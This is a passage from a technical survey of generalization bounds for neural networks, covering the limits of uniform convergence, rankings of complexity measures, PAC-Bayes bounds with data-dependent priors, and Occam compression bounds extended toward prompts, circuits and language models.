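The random-label experiments had ruled out bounds based on all the functions a network can compute. The natural response was to consider only the functions that the training algorithm picks, and Nagarajan and Kolter restricted the class as far as possible. They take a collection C of training sets with a total probability of at least 1 − δ, and keep only the classifiers that training produces on members of C. A bound for C must be at least |true error − measured error| for every remaining classifier on every data set in C. The *tightest algorithm-dependent bound* is the smallest such bound over all choices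 of C.

With δ = 0.05, a training set S falls outside C at most 5 percent of the time. The same is true of S′, because it has the same distribution. Both are therefore in C for at least 90 percent of draws, and in almost all of these cases the classifier trained on S has a true error near zero but a measured error of 100 percent on S′. The bound has to cover this classifier on S′, so it must be at least as large as the gap between the two errors, which is more than 99.9 percent.

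A different choice of C doesn't help. Each classifier has its own bad data set, but the 5 percent of data sets that the bound may exclude must be the same for all classifiers. In the general theorem, when D is large enough compared with n, the generalization gap is at most ε while the tightest bound is at least 1 − ε.

The example also reproduces the pattern from MNIST. The weight vector's length is about 6√n, mostly because of the accumulated noise. A standard norm bound divides this length by √n, so it stays constant however much data the learner gets.

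### Two spheres

A linear classifier with a thousand noise coordinates per training example is very different from a neural network, so Nagarajan and Kolter looked for the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. They trained it with SGD to separate points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. They used training sets of about 4,000 to 65,000 points, and test error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training points.

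Nagarajan and Kolter built the bad data set by moving each training point straight across to the other sphere and switching its label. The points are spread uniformly over both spheres, so the new set has the same distribution as the old one. The network misclassified every point in the new set, even when there were about 60,000 of them, although nobody had trained it to do so.

The network can misclassify the moved points and still have a low test error because its decision boundary can bend around the training points without affecting the places where fresh points land. Each moved point is only 0.1 away from a training point, whereas a fresh point is almost always more than 1.2 away from every training point. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD generally finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have many "microscopic fluctuations". The evidence here comes from networks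 trained on an invented task, and they note that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with explicit regularization such as weight decay.

### One-sided bounds and surrogates

The proof relies on a classifier whose error on S′ is much higher than its true error. A user needs a guarantee against the opposite case, where the true error is far above the measured one. That can't happen in the linear example, because every classifier that remains in the class has a true error near zero. A one-sided bound therefore holds, but only trivially, since proving it this way requires knowing the true errors in advance. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not cover one-sided uniform convergence. They reply that existing techniques bound both sides, and that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which penalize a model for its distance from a prior fixed beforehand and are usually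 presented as one-sided, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, proposed applying uniform convergence to a different function. Let h be the trained classifier and Q a *surrogate*, a similar classifier that depends less closely on the training data. On average over training sets,

gap of h = (true error of h − true error of Q) + (gap of Q) + (measured error of Q − measured error of h).

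Uniform convergence only has to control the middle term. Their example uses inputs of 2d bits, and the label records whether at most half of the bits are ones. The learner errs only on the exact opposites of its training inputs, where every bit is switched. These opposites are a tiny fraction of all inputs, but together they form an ordinary data set, so uniform convergence fails as before. The surrogate replaces the first k bits of each training input with random bits, redrawn for every new test point. It then has only about a 2^(−k) chance of getting any particular opposite wrong. For 1,000 examples of 100 bits, their formula bounds the original learner's average gap at 1.4 percent if the surrogate replaces 20 bits, and at about 0.001 percent if it replaces 30.

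This answers the claim that uniform convergence is useless here, but the other two terms need their own proofs. Nagarajan and Kolter had already observed that deleting the noise weights w₂ leaves a good classifier with a small bound, and had objected that such a bound does not fully explain why the original classifier generalizes. Negrea and colleagues accept that uniform convergence provides only part of the explanation and that the rest comes from elsewhere. They also warn that the method can become circular. For instance, if Q is h itself, the formula only restates the problem.

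A guarantee proved for a replacement network likewise needs a separate bound on the substitution error.

Negrea and colleagues also studied linear regression with more features than examples, using a model fitted to noiseless labels as the surrogate. They later corrected an error in that analysis by adopting stronger assumptions. In *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied regression with Gaussian data. They applied uniform convergence only to predictors that fit the training data exactly, and recovered known results on when the smallest such predictor generalizes. This restriction rules out Nagarajan and Kolter's bad pairs, because a predictor that is wrong about every example in S′ is excluded when S′ is the training data.

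*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) extends the negative result to bounds that divide a constant by a power of the classification margin. It proves that in a similar linear problem such bounds stay above a fixed constant for nearly half of all training sets, even for the classifier with the largest possible margin. The dispute has not been settled for practical networks. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) lists results on both sides and calls the matter unclear "after much investigation".

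### Ranking thousands of networks

The MNIST experiment tested only a few bounds and varied one setting at a time. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared 40 complexity measures, some from theorems and some from observation. They chose three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and batch size, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. Repeated runs and a second data set brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

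For each pair of networks, they checked whether the one with the higher complexity also had the larger generalization gap. Kendall's rank correlation summarizes these comparisons. It is 1 if the measure orders every pair correctly, −1 if it orders every pair incorrectly, and about 0 if the measure is uninformative. The table gives the correlation over all networks, then the average correlation when only one setting changes.

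| Measure | All networks | Depth | Width | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.91 | −0.17 | 0 |
| Spectral norm bound | −0.54 | −0.91 | −0.24 | −0.67 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.26 | 0.53 | −0.17 | −0.72 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| PAC-Bayes measure | 0.29 | 0.55 | −0.09 | 0.71 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the weights | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
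| True gap with random noise added | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

The path norm sums the products of squared weights along every path from input to output. Sharpness measures how small a change in the weights is enough to spoil the fit to the training data. Sharpness was the best of these measures and ordered about 74 percent of pairs correctly. The spectral bound ordered only 23 percent correctly, so the network with the higher bound usually generalized better.

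A good average can still be misleading. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure based only on network depth, with ties broken at random, would score 0.36 over all networks, almost as high as the path norm. They therefore also computed a correlation for each setting separately and averaged the results. By that method, the depth measure scores 0.11 and the path norm 0.31.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected to any averaging in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020). They argued that a theory should be judged by its worst case, because a measure that fails under some change has not captured the cause of generalization. They made about 1.6 million comparisons of 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Each comparison used two configurations that differed in one setting, and they discarded pairs whose difference in generalization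 was too small to distinguish from noise. Every measure had at least one single-setting change whose effect it predicted wrongly every time.

That standard is severe, and the detailed results are more encouraging. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, although some bounds based on weight norms rose with more data in small, shallow networks, as Nagarajan and Kolter had found in larger ones. No measure predicted the effect of depth well over the whole range, but a few related to PAC-Bayes did well over part of it. Predictions about width were harder to judge because widening these networks hardly changed how well they generalized, so only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons passed the noise filter.

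### A limit on every estimator

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that no measure of a very broad type can be accurate in all cases, so these failures may not simply mean that nobody had found the right measure yet. Their first theorem covers any estimate of the true error that uses only the training set, the learned function and the hypothesis class.

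Suppose the class shatters a set of d images, the true labels are random, and each learner trains on d/2 examples. One learner has a fixed preference for a particular function, which happens to be the true one, so its true error is zero. Another picks at random among the functions that fit the examples. Its predictions on the unseen images are guesses, so its true error is about 25 percent or more. In both cases the estimator receives a training set and a function that fits it perfectly, and these don't identify the learner. Any single error estimate is therefore off by about 12.5 percentage points or more for one of the two.

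One could also give the estimator a full description of the learning algorithm, but Gastpar and colleagues show that this leads to a trade-off. If an algorithm learns some kinds of problem well from limited data, it fails on other problems that produce similar training sets, and no estimator can reliably tell the two situations apart. In one of their examples, with 11 possible labels, the learner's true error is either zero or about 91 percent. Any estimator has more than a 40 percent chance of being off by at least 45 percentage points, while a random guess between the two values would be wrong half the time.

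These theorems apply to far more bounds than Nagarajan and Kolter's result, which concerned only uniform convergence. They do not show that a bound must be loose for a particular network trained on photographs. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a bound state the data distributions or algorithms for which it is meant to be tight, and they acknowledge that some researchers think it unimportant for a bound to be tight in all cases. The theorems also do not cover bounds computed from held-out data, because the estimator they consider has no access to fresh data.

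### Whether a bound tracks what it bounds

The measurements and theorems suggest testing whether a bound changes with the quantity it bounds when the data, width or training changes, as a useful bound must. Nagarajan and Kolter similarly wrote that a bound should shrink with more data at the same rate as the generalization gap, depend on width and depth as the gap does, and rise when someone corrupts the labels. They also wanted it to be small and to apply to the original network instead of a modified one.

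The test also applies to explanations. Deleting an important part of a circuit should weaken a faithfulness guarantee, and restoring that part should strengthen it. Rescaling the network's weights without changing any output should leave the guarantee unchanged. A held-out bound passes easily, though Dziugaite and colleagues call it "essentially silent" as a theory of generalization.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, turned the idea into an audit and found that many popular measures fail it. They trained a ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network, on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. With SGD, the path norm started at about 100,000 on small training sets. It dropped to about 0.1 when they switched to Adam, another common training method, at the same learning rate, and rose back above 100,000 when they reduced Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001. The test error barely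 changed. They also proved that, for networks whose outputs do not depend on the scale of the weights, two matched training schedules can produce identical functions at every step while the weights grow enormously in one of them. Any measure based on the raw size of the weights will then differ between the two runs, even though the functions are the same.

Other measures vary too little. A standard PAC-Bayes measure barely changed with the training method, but it also gave nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty. Even the tightest compression bounds had a complexity term that stayed almost constant as the training set grew, so a bound can be numerically tight without reflecting why a model performs well.

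One objection to the audit is that training methods affect generalization, so a measure should respond to them. Zhang and Louis agree, and ask only that the measure not change when the predictions stay the same. The measure that did best in their tests estimates how likely a network with random weights is to fit the training labels. It tracked both the difficulty of the data and the benefit of more examples. But it ignores the training method by construction, so it can't be used to explain why one method generalizes better than another.

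Some newer bounds pass parts of the test. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) derives a bound from the whole course of training. Its main term followed the generalization gap and rose with the share of random labels, but this was shown only for a network with 400 hidden units trained on 4,000 pictures of cats and dogs. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) reports similar success for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the learning rate and batch size change, and also tests changes in width, depth, label noise and the amount of data. Estimating that bound required training six models on different splits of the data, so it is better suited to describing a training procedure than to certifying a single trained network.

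In experiments from June 2026, the bound in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) still grew with network width, as width to the power 0.27 in one set of runs and 0.38 in another. At those rates, making a network ten times as wide roughly doubles the bound, although test error falls slightly.

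## PAC-Bayes bounds and priors that depend on data

Several of the better measures in the ranking experiments came from PAC-Bayes theory, which also produced the first informative error bounds for networks with far more weights than training images. A *PAC-Bayes bound* includes a penalty that grows as the learned distribution over weights gets further from a prior fixed beforehand. This penalty depends on the solution that training found, not on the size of the hypothesis class.

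### Paying for one solution instead of the whole class

The finite-class formula divides the acceptable risk δ equally among all |H| functions, but the shares don't have to be equal. Before looking at the data, a theorist can give each function h a probability P(h), with the probabilities adding up to 1, and allow h a share δP(h) of the risk. Hoeffding's inequality then gives, for every function at once,

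true error of h ≤ measured error of h + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

If P is uniform, ln(1/P(h)) equals ln|H| and the bound reduces to the old formula. But for a function with a prior probability of one in a thousand, the term is only ln 1,000, or about 6.9, even if the class contains 2^32,000,000 others. The prior is chosen in advance, and the bound is tighter for functions to which it gives higher probability.

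Network weights vary continuously, and a smooth prior gives any single setting a probability of zero, so the price of one exact setting is infinite. PAC-Bayes theory avoids this by bounding the error of a *randomized classifier*, which draws new weights from a distribution Q each time it makes a prediction. David McAllester proved the first theorems of this kind in the late 1990s. In a sharper version by John Langford and Matthias Seeger, which Dziugaite and Roy use, the following holds for every Q at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

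kl( ê(Q) ‖ e(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) ) / (n − 1).

Here ê(Q) is the randomized classifier's average training error and e(Q) is its average true error. P is the *prior*, a distribution over weights that must not depend on the n examples. Q is the *posterior*, which may depend on them in any way. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(q(w)/p(w)) over weights w drawn from Q, where q and p are the two densities. It is zero when Q equals P, and it grows as Q concentrates on weights that P considered unlikely. The small kl is the same quantity for two biased coins:

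kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln( (1 − a)/(1 − b) ).

The bound on the true error is the largest e(Q) that satisfies the inequality. A simpler but looser bound is the training error plus the square root of half the right-hand side.

*Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021) warns against taking "prior" and "posterior" in their Bayesian sense. The prior is only a reference distribution, and the posterior need not be derived from it by Bayes' rule. A badly chosen prior makes the bound loose, but the bound still holds.

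For neural networks, P and Q are usually Gaussian. If both have standard deviation σ for every weight, and their centres are w₀ and w, then

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / 2σ².

A larger σ lowers this penalty, but it also adds noise to the weights, which tends to raise the training error. The bound is therefore tightest for a network whose training error stays low when its weights are noisy. Dziugaite and Roy's working hypothesis was that SGD finds good solutions only when they are surrounded by a large volume of solutions that are nearly as good.

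### The first informative bounds for large networks

Langford and Rich Caruana had tried this idea in 2001 on networks with two hidden units and several hundred training examples. They tested how far each weight could move before the training error rose by about one percentage point, and used these tolerances to set the spread of Q. The method fails for large networks, where changing a single weight often barely affects the error.

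Dziugaite and Roy instead used gradient descent to find the distribution. They took 55,000 MNIST images and grouped the digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. After training a network in the ordinary way, they placed a Gaussian around each weight. They then ran 200,000 steps of gradient descent on a smooth version of the bound, adjusting the centre and spread of every Gaussian. They centred the prior on the network's random initial weights, which don't depend on the data. The results for five of their networks, with errors and bounds in percent, are as follows.

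| Hidden layers | Weights | Upper limit on VC dimension | Test error, original network | Test error, randomized network | KL term | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 26 million | 1.8 | 3.4 | 5,144 | 16.1 |
| Two of 300 | 326,000 | 26 million | 1.5 | 3.4 | 5,791 | 17.0 |
| Three of 600 | 1,193,000 | 121 million | 1.3 | 3.2 | 7,861 | 20.1 |
| Two of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 187 million | 1.5 | 3.5 | 8,558 | 22.3 |
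| One of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 26 million | 50.8 | 50.3 | 201,131 | 135.2 |

For the first network, the KL term is about 0.094 per image, and the randomized network's training error is 2.8 percent. Solving the inequality gives an error bound of 16.1 percent, whereas the looser square-root version would give 24.5 percent. The VC bound for the same network is 333 percent.

The bound also passes the random-label test. The last network has the same architecture as the first, but fitting random labels moved its weights much further from the prior, making the KL divergence 39 times as large. The margin that the bound adds to the training error is then above 100 percent by itself, so the bound gives no guarantee for this network.

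Still, the 16.1 percent bound is almost five times the randomized network's test error. A held-out bound computed from the 10,000 test images limits the original network's error to about 2.3 percent. The PAC-Bayes bound also rises with network size, from 17.0 percent for two layers of 300 units to 22.3 percent for two layers of 1,200, although the test error is the same. Dziugaite and Roy suggest that part of this increase may be an artefact, because larger networks have many more symmetries and the calculation does not exploit them.

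### Moving the prior closer

The KL term is large because the prior's centre, a random starting point, contains no information about digits. In 2007 Amiran Ambroladze, Emilio Parrado-Hernández and John Shawe-Taylor proposed learning the prior from some of the data. As *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) points out, the theorem only requires the prior to be independent of the examples that measure the error. With a *data-dependent prior*, the calculation goes like this:

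1. Train the network on part of the training data, for example half.
2. Centre the prior on the resulting weights.
3. Train on all the data, and centre the posterior on the final weights.
4. Measure the error and compute the bound on the other half only, with n reduced accordingly.

Suppose there are 50,000 images, σ is 0.1, and the final randomized network gets 2 percent of the images wrong. Its weights lie at a distance of 20 from their random starting point, so a prior centred there gives a KL term of 20² / (2 · 0.1²) = 20,000. Suppose also that training on half the images brings the weights within a distance of 2 of their final values. The bounds below hold with 95 percent confidence.

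| Centre of the prior | Distance to final weights | KL term | Images left for the bound | Bound on true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights | 20 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 39% |
| Weights after training on half the images | 2 | 200 | 25,000 | 4.4% |
| The final weights themselves | 0 | 0 | 25,000 | 2.5% |

Cutting the distance by a factor of ten cuts the KL term by a factor of a hundred, while halving the number of images only doubles the KL term per image. The last row is valid only if the final weights were trained without the second half of the images.

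In *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of networks on the same initial portion of the data, in the same order. One network then continued with the full training set, while the other had only that initial portion. Their final weights were far more alike than those of independent runs, which suggests that most of the variability in SGD arises early in training.

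They also proved that a data-dependent prior can give a tighter bound than every prior chosen without data, even one chosen by someone who knows the true distribution. Their example adapts Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, whose weights accumulate noise from the training inputs. Dziugaite and colleagues shrank the training steps over time, so that the earliest of the 100 examples contribute the most noise. A prior chosen without data cannot account for that noise, and even the best one gives a vacuous bound for the form of the theorem they study. When the prior can depend on the first 24 examples, the bound drops to about 15 percent.

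In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) trained larger networks by minimizing PAC-Bayes bounds directly, with priors learned in the same way. Both groups found that the learned prior accounted for most of the improvement. The table gives the randomized networks' bounds and test errors in percent.

| Source | Network and data | Share of data for the prior | Bound | Test error |
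|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and colleagues | Two hidden layers of 600, MNIST | None | 30.3 | 11.6 |
| Dziugaite and colleagues | The same | 70% | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Four-layer convolutional, MNIST | None | 21.7 | 5.1 |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | The same | 50% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | 15-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 70% | 18.1 | 14.6 |

These bounds are for classification into all ten classes, and the CIFAR-10 network has about 13 million weights. Dziugaite and colleagues obtained a bound of about 23 percent on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-20 with an error of about 20 percent. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also found, over more than 600 training runs on a tenth of MNIST, that networks with lower certificates tended to have lower test errors.

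A 2019 preprint by Rivasplata and others reported a much better bound of 2.3 percent on MNIST, with a prior centred on random weights. Dziugaite and colleagues corresponded with them but still could not reproduce the bound, and got the 30.3 percent in the table. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later reported 31.6 percent for the same architecture.

All these networks were trained to make the bound small. When Dziugaite and colleagues kept the posterior centred on the weights that ordinary SGD had found, their best MNIST bound was about 11 percent, compared with 46 percent for the best earlier result. But the bound became looser the longer they trained the network to fit its data.

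### Certifying without explaining

The worked example also shows that these bounds can certify a network without explaining why it generalizes. As more of the training goes into learning the prior, the KL term goes to zero and the bound becomes a held-out bound on a network that was already good.

The results of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues come close to this limit. On MNIST, the network at the centre of the learned prior had a test error of 1.04 percent before the second stage of training, and the final randomized network had the same error. On CIFAR-10, the second stage lowered the error only from 14.9 to 14.6 percent. If the first network's error on the 15,000 reserved images was also 14.9 percent, Hoeffding's inequality bounds its true error at 15.9 percent. The PAC-Bayes certificate for the final network is weaker, at 18.1 percent, even though that network is slightly more accurate.

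*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) makes this comparison explicitly. It treats Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the prior network alone, as the simplest data-dependent bound. It argues that only a prior chosen without the data can account for all of learning, and builds such priors from description length. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the prior, which must put enough probability on good networks for the bound to be small. With 50,000 images, keeping the KL term below 0.01 per image means keeping it below 500 in total. A prior can achieve that if a fraction e^(−500) of its networks, or about one in 10^217, are good. This is a weak requirement, but a prior centred on random weights apparently does not meet it in any form researchers have been able to use. A learned prior meets it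 easily, but leaves unexplained how the first stage of training found such good weights.

Dziugaite and colleagues answer that a held-out bound reserves data that plays no part in training, whereas here the final network learns from every example. The KL term then measures how far the second part of the data moves the weights. If it moves them very little, the algorithm is stable, and stability is a property of SGD and the data that theorists could try to derive. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that someone who only wants the tightest guarantee should train on nearly all the data and keep a small part for a Hoeffding-style test.

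This answer works best when the prior is based on little data and the network still learns something from the remaining examples, as in the linear example with 24 of 100 inputs. It is weak for the tightest certificates, where the network learns almost nothing in the second stage. The bound then correctly shows that the last part of training was stable, but the network had already learned to recognize digits in the first part.

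The method is also useful when labelled data is scarce. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compares PAC-Bayes certificates, computed on all the training data, with held-out bounds on four benchmarks for judging whether text is harmful. When only a very small share of the data was held out, the PAC-Bayes certificate was tighter by up to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The held-out bounds became tighter than the certificates once the held-out share reached about 10 percent on two benchmarks and 1 percent on a third. On the fourth, the two stayed within 0.03 of each other.

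A newer technique reduces the drawback of splitting the data. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) describes recursive PAC-Bayes, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024. It divides the data into several parts and uses the posterior from each part as the prior for the next. Each step bounds how much the new posterior's error exceeds a fixed fraction of the previous posterior's error, then adds that fraction of the previous bound. Even so, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) calls the best bounds for neural networks "significantly weaker" than estimates from an ordinary train/test split.

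### The randomized network and the deployed one

Every bound in the two tables of experimental results applies to a randomized network. Dziugaite and Roy's bound of 16.1 percent limits the average error of a network that redraws its 471,000 weights for each image. It does not limit the error of the network they first trained, or of the one at the centre of the distribution from which the weights are drawn, because any single setting of the weights contributes nothing to the average. People normally deploy a network with fixed weights, which these bounds do not cover.

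The difference in performance between the randomized network and the network at its centre can be large or negligible. In the MNIST experiments of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues with a random prior, the randomized network had a test error of 5.1 percent and the central network 2.6 percent. With a learned prior, both had a test error of about 1.0 percent. The small difference with a learned prior is reassuring, but the evidence for it comes from the test set, not the theorem.

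A PAC-Bayes bound on the average error also limits the error of a majority vote over many draws of the weights. The vote can be wrong on an image only if at least half of the draws are wrong on it, so its error is at most twice the average. For Dziugaite and Roy's first network, this gives a bound of 32.2 percent. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) develops bounds for fixed predictors and applies them to such votes. For a single setting of the weights, the usual conversions add a large penalty. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, the converted bound is close to 100 percent even though the classifier almost never errs.

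Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, claim to bound the error of 30 ImageNet networks as released, the largest with 645 million weights. Instead of using PAC-Bayes, they divide the input space into 200 regions, count the training images in each, and add a term based on those counts to the training error. For one large vision transformer with a test error of 20.3 percent, the bound ranges from 30.0 to 40.1 percent, depending on how they draw the regions.

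The added term, however, does not depend on the network. With randomly drawn regions, it is 36.65 points for all 30 networks. The theorem assumes only independent samples and a bounded loss, and it allows the network to depend on the training set. It should therefore also cover the Inception V3 network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random ImageNet labels. That network's training error was 4.8 percent, which would put its true error at no more than 41.5 percent, but it gets about 99.9 percent of new images wrong, so the theorem cannot be correct as stated. Its proof holds the trained network fixed and treats the training images in each region as fresh samples, even though the network was trained on them. If the network were independent of the images, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 0.1 points instead of 36.65.

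### Priors for prompts

When the learner chooses from a discrete set, a PAC-Bayes bound can apply directly to the deployed predictor instead of a randomized one, because a single choice can have positive prior probability. In prompt engineering, for example, the model's weights stay fixed, the user searches for an instruction that works well on some examples, and the hypothesis class is the set of all possible texts. In 2023 Akinwande and colleagues used the probability a language model assigns to each prompt as the prior. For image classification with plenty of data, their bounds were often within a few percentage points of the test error.

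Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried the same approach with at most 160 examples. They used an automatic optimizer that edited a prompt for detecting hate speech with Gemini 2.0 Flash to minimize the bound. They made the prior more informative by first giving the language model a short description of the task, which made prompts about hate speech more probable.

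With this prior, the optimizer selected the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a training error of 13.1 percent, a test error of 11.2 percent and a bound of 46.8 percent at 90 percent confidence. With an empty description, it selected a less probable wording, and the bound was 88.2 percent. When it maximized accuracy on the examples alone, it produced a long, detailed question that overfitted, with a training error of 8.7 percent and a test error of 14.1 percent. The prior penalized this prompt enough to make its bound vacuous.

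These bounds cover the prompt as a user would deploy it, but they are weak. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question gives an error of 50 percent, and 160 fresh examples with the same measured error would support a bound of about 22 percent. Madras and colleagues also tried a task description fitted to prompts that had succeeded in an earlier run. It gave a looser bound of 69.5 percent, and such a prior is valid only if the earlier run used different examples.

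Circuits are discrete too, so the same calculation works for them. With a uniform prior over all subsets of 144 attention heads, a circuit chosen and tested on the same 10,000 prompts had a margin of 7.2 points. Suppose an analyst instead uses half of the prompts to find a draft circuit, then fixes a prior under which each head independently stays in or out of the draft circuit, as it was, with probability 95 percent. If the analyst then revises the draft using all the prompts and adds or removes three heads in total, ln(1/P) is about 16, compared with 100 under the uniform prior. The margin, computed on the other 5,000 prompts, is 4.4 points. A held-out bound on the unrevised draft would have a margin of 1.7 points, so the revision is worthwhile only if it makes the circuit at least 2.7 points more faithful.

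## Compression bounds, from small image classifiers to large language models

An analyst can list the candidate prompts or circuits and assign each one a prior probability. The same is true of whole networks stored as files, and compression bounds use the length of the file to measure a network's complexity.

### The Occam bound

Suppose a theorist fixes a code before seeing the data. The code gives each model h a string of L(h) bits, and no string is the beginning of another, so a decoder always knows where a string ends. A decoder that reads fair coin tosses will then produce h with probability 2^(−L(h)). These probabilities add up to at most 1, so they can serve as the prior P(h). Since ln(1/P(h)) is now L(h) ln 2, the bound for a single function with a prior becomes

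true error ≤ training error + √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

This is the *Occam bound*, named after the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. L is the model's *description length*, the number of bits needed to write it down in a code fixed beforehand. The bound covers one fixed network, not a randomized one. An ordinary compressed file can serve as the code, because marking the length of an 8,000-bit file takes only about 26 more bits. Anything settled before the data arrive, such as the architecture or a random seed, adds nothing to L. Choices made afterwards add bits; for example, recording which of eight settings worked best takes three.

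The table applies the formula to 60,000 training examples, the size of MNIST, with 95 percent confidence.

| What the code writes down | Bits | Bits per example | Bound on the gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million weights at 32 bits each | 38,400,000 | 640 | 1,489 |
| 1.2 million weights at 2 bits each | 2,400,000 | 40 | 372 |
| The 60,000 labels, in ten classes | 199,316 | 3.3 | 107 |
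| A network compressed to 1,000 bytes | 8,000 | 0.13 | 21.5 |

The bound becomes vacuous once the code takes more than about 2.9 bits per example. It passes the random-label test because a label in a ten-class problem takes 3.3 bits. A code has at most 2^L strings of L bits or fewer, and each network fits only one of the 10^60,000 possible labelings of the training images. If the labels are random, the chance that any network with a description under 199,000 bits fits them all is less than one in 10^95. A network that memorizes random labels therefore has a long description in practically any code fixed beforehand, so its bound is above 100 percent.

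A code that describes small circuits in fewer bits can also reduce the margin for them. With 10,000 prompts, a uniform prior over all subsets of 32,000 connections gave a margin of 105 points. If the code instead specifies how many connections the circuit has and then which ones, a circuit of 200 connections takes about 1,760 bits, and the margin falls to 25 points. For 50 connections, it falls to 14 points.

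### A compressed network in place of the original

In 2018 Arora and colleagues derived short descriptions of trained networks from their tendency to damp noise as it passes through the layers. For each weight matrix A, their algorithm draws k random matrices M₁, …, Mₖ with entries of +1 and −1. It stores only the k numbers ⟨A, Mⱼ⟩, each the sum of the products of matching entries, and rebuilds the layer as the average of ⟨A, Mⱼ⟩Mⱼ. The random matrices don't depend on the data, so they don't add to the length of the description. The rebuilding error resembles random noise, which the later layers shrink, and a layer that damps noise strongly needs few numbers. An AlexNet trained on true labels damped noise more than one trained on shuffled labels, as the theory requires.

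If the compressed network g has q numbers with r possible values each, and the original network f and g give nearly the same scores on every training example, then with high probability

true error of g ≤ (share of training examples on which f has a margin of at most γ) + O( √( q ln r / n ) ).

Ignoring constants, logarithms and depth, the method compressed a late layer of VGG-19 from 2.36 million weights to about 22,700 numbers, or 1 percent. But it expanded some early layers, including one that went from 590,000 weights to 3.46 million numbers. That is 69 numbers for every training image, so the bound is still vacuous, though it improves on the earlier norm bounds by many orders of magnitude.

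The theorem also bounds the error of g, not f. The two networks agree closely on the training images, but the proof doesn't show that they agree on new ones. Arora and colleagues stated this limitation and left fixing it to future work. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) later extended the bounds to the original network, but those bounds were already vacuous for VGG-19.

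Fresh data can link a certified proxy g to the original model f. Whenever f makes a mistake, either g makes one too or the two disagree, so f's error is at most g's error plus their rate of disagreement. A held-out bound can limit that rate without labels. The other option is to deploy the proxy, as in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan.

Later researchers made compression part of training. For ImageNet's 1.28 million images, the code has to stay below about 3.7 million bits, or 460 kilobytes, to leave any guarantee at all. A network with 25 million weights would have to manage on 0.15 bits per weight. Wenda Zhou and colleagues published non-vacuous bounds at this scale in 2019 by combining compression with PAC-Bayes theory. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, the 2022 paper by Sanae Lotfi and others, restricts what training can change. It sets the weights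 to

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ is the random starting point and P is a fixed random matrix that turns a short vector w into a change in every weight. Training adjusts only w, so the code consists of a random seed and a compressed copy of w. Wilson cites an error bound of 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10 from this work, for a network with millions of weights. That figure relies on a data-dependent prior, so it does not charge for the whole of training.

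### Language models, by documents and by tokens

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Uniform guessing among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 15.6 bits per token, so a bound above that level is vacuous.

The Occam bound does not apply to this loss as it stands, because a model that gives the actual token a probability near zero can have an arbitrarily large loss. Theorists therefore bound a smoothed model, which mixes the original predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing:

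smoothed probability = (1 − α) · (model's probability) + α/V.

The loss on any token is now at most log₂(V/α) bits, where V is the vocabulary size. The margin in the Occam bound is multiplied by the range of the loss.

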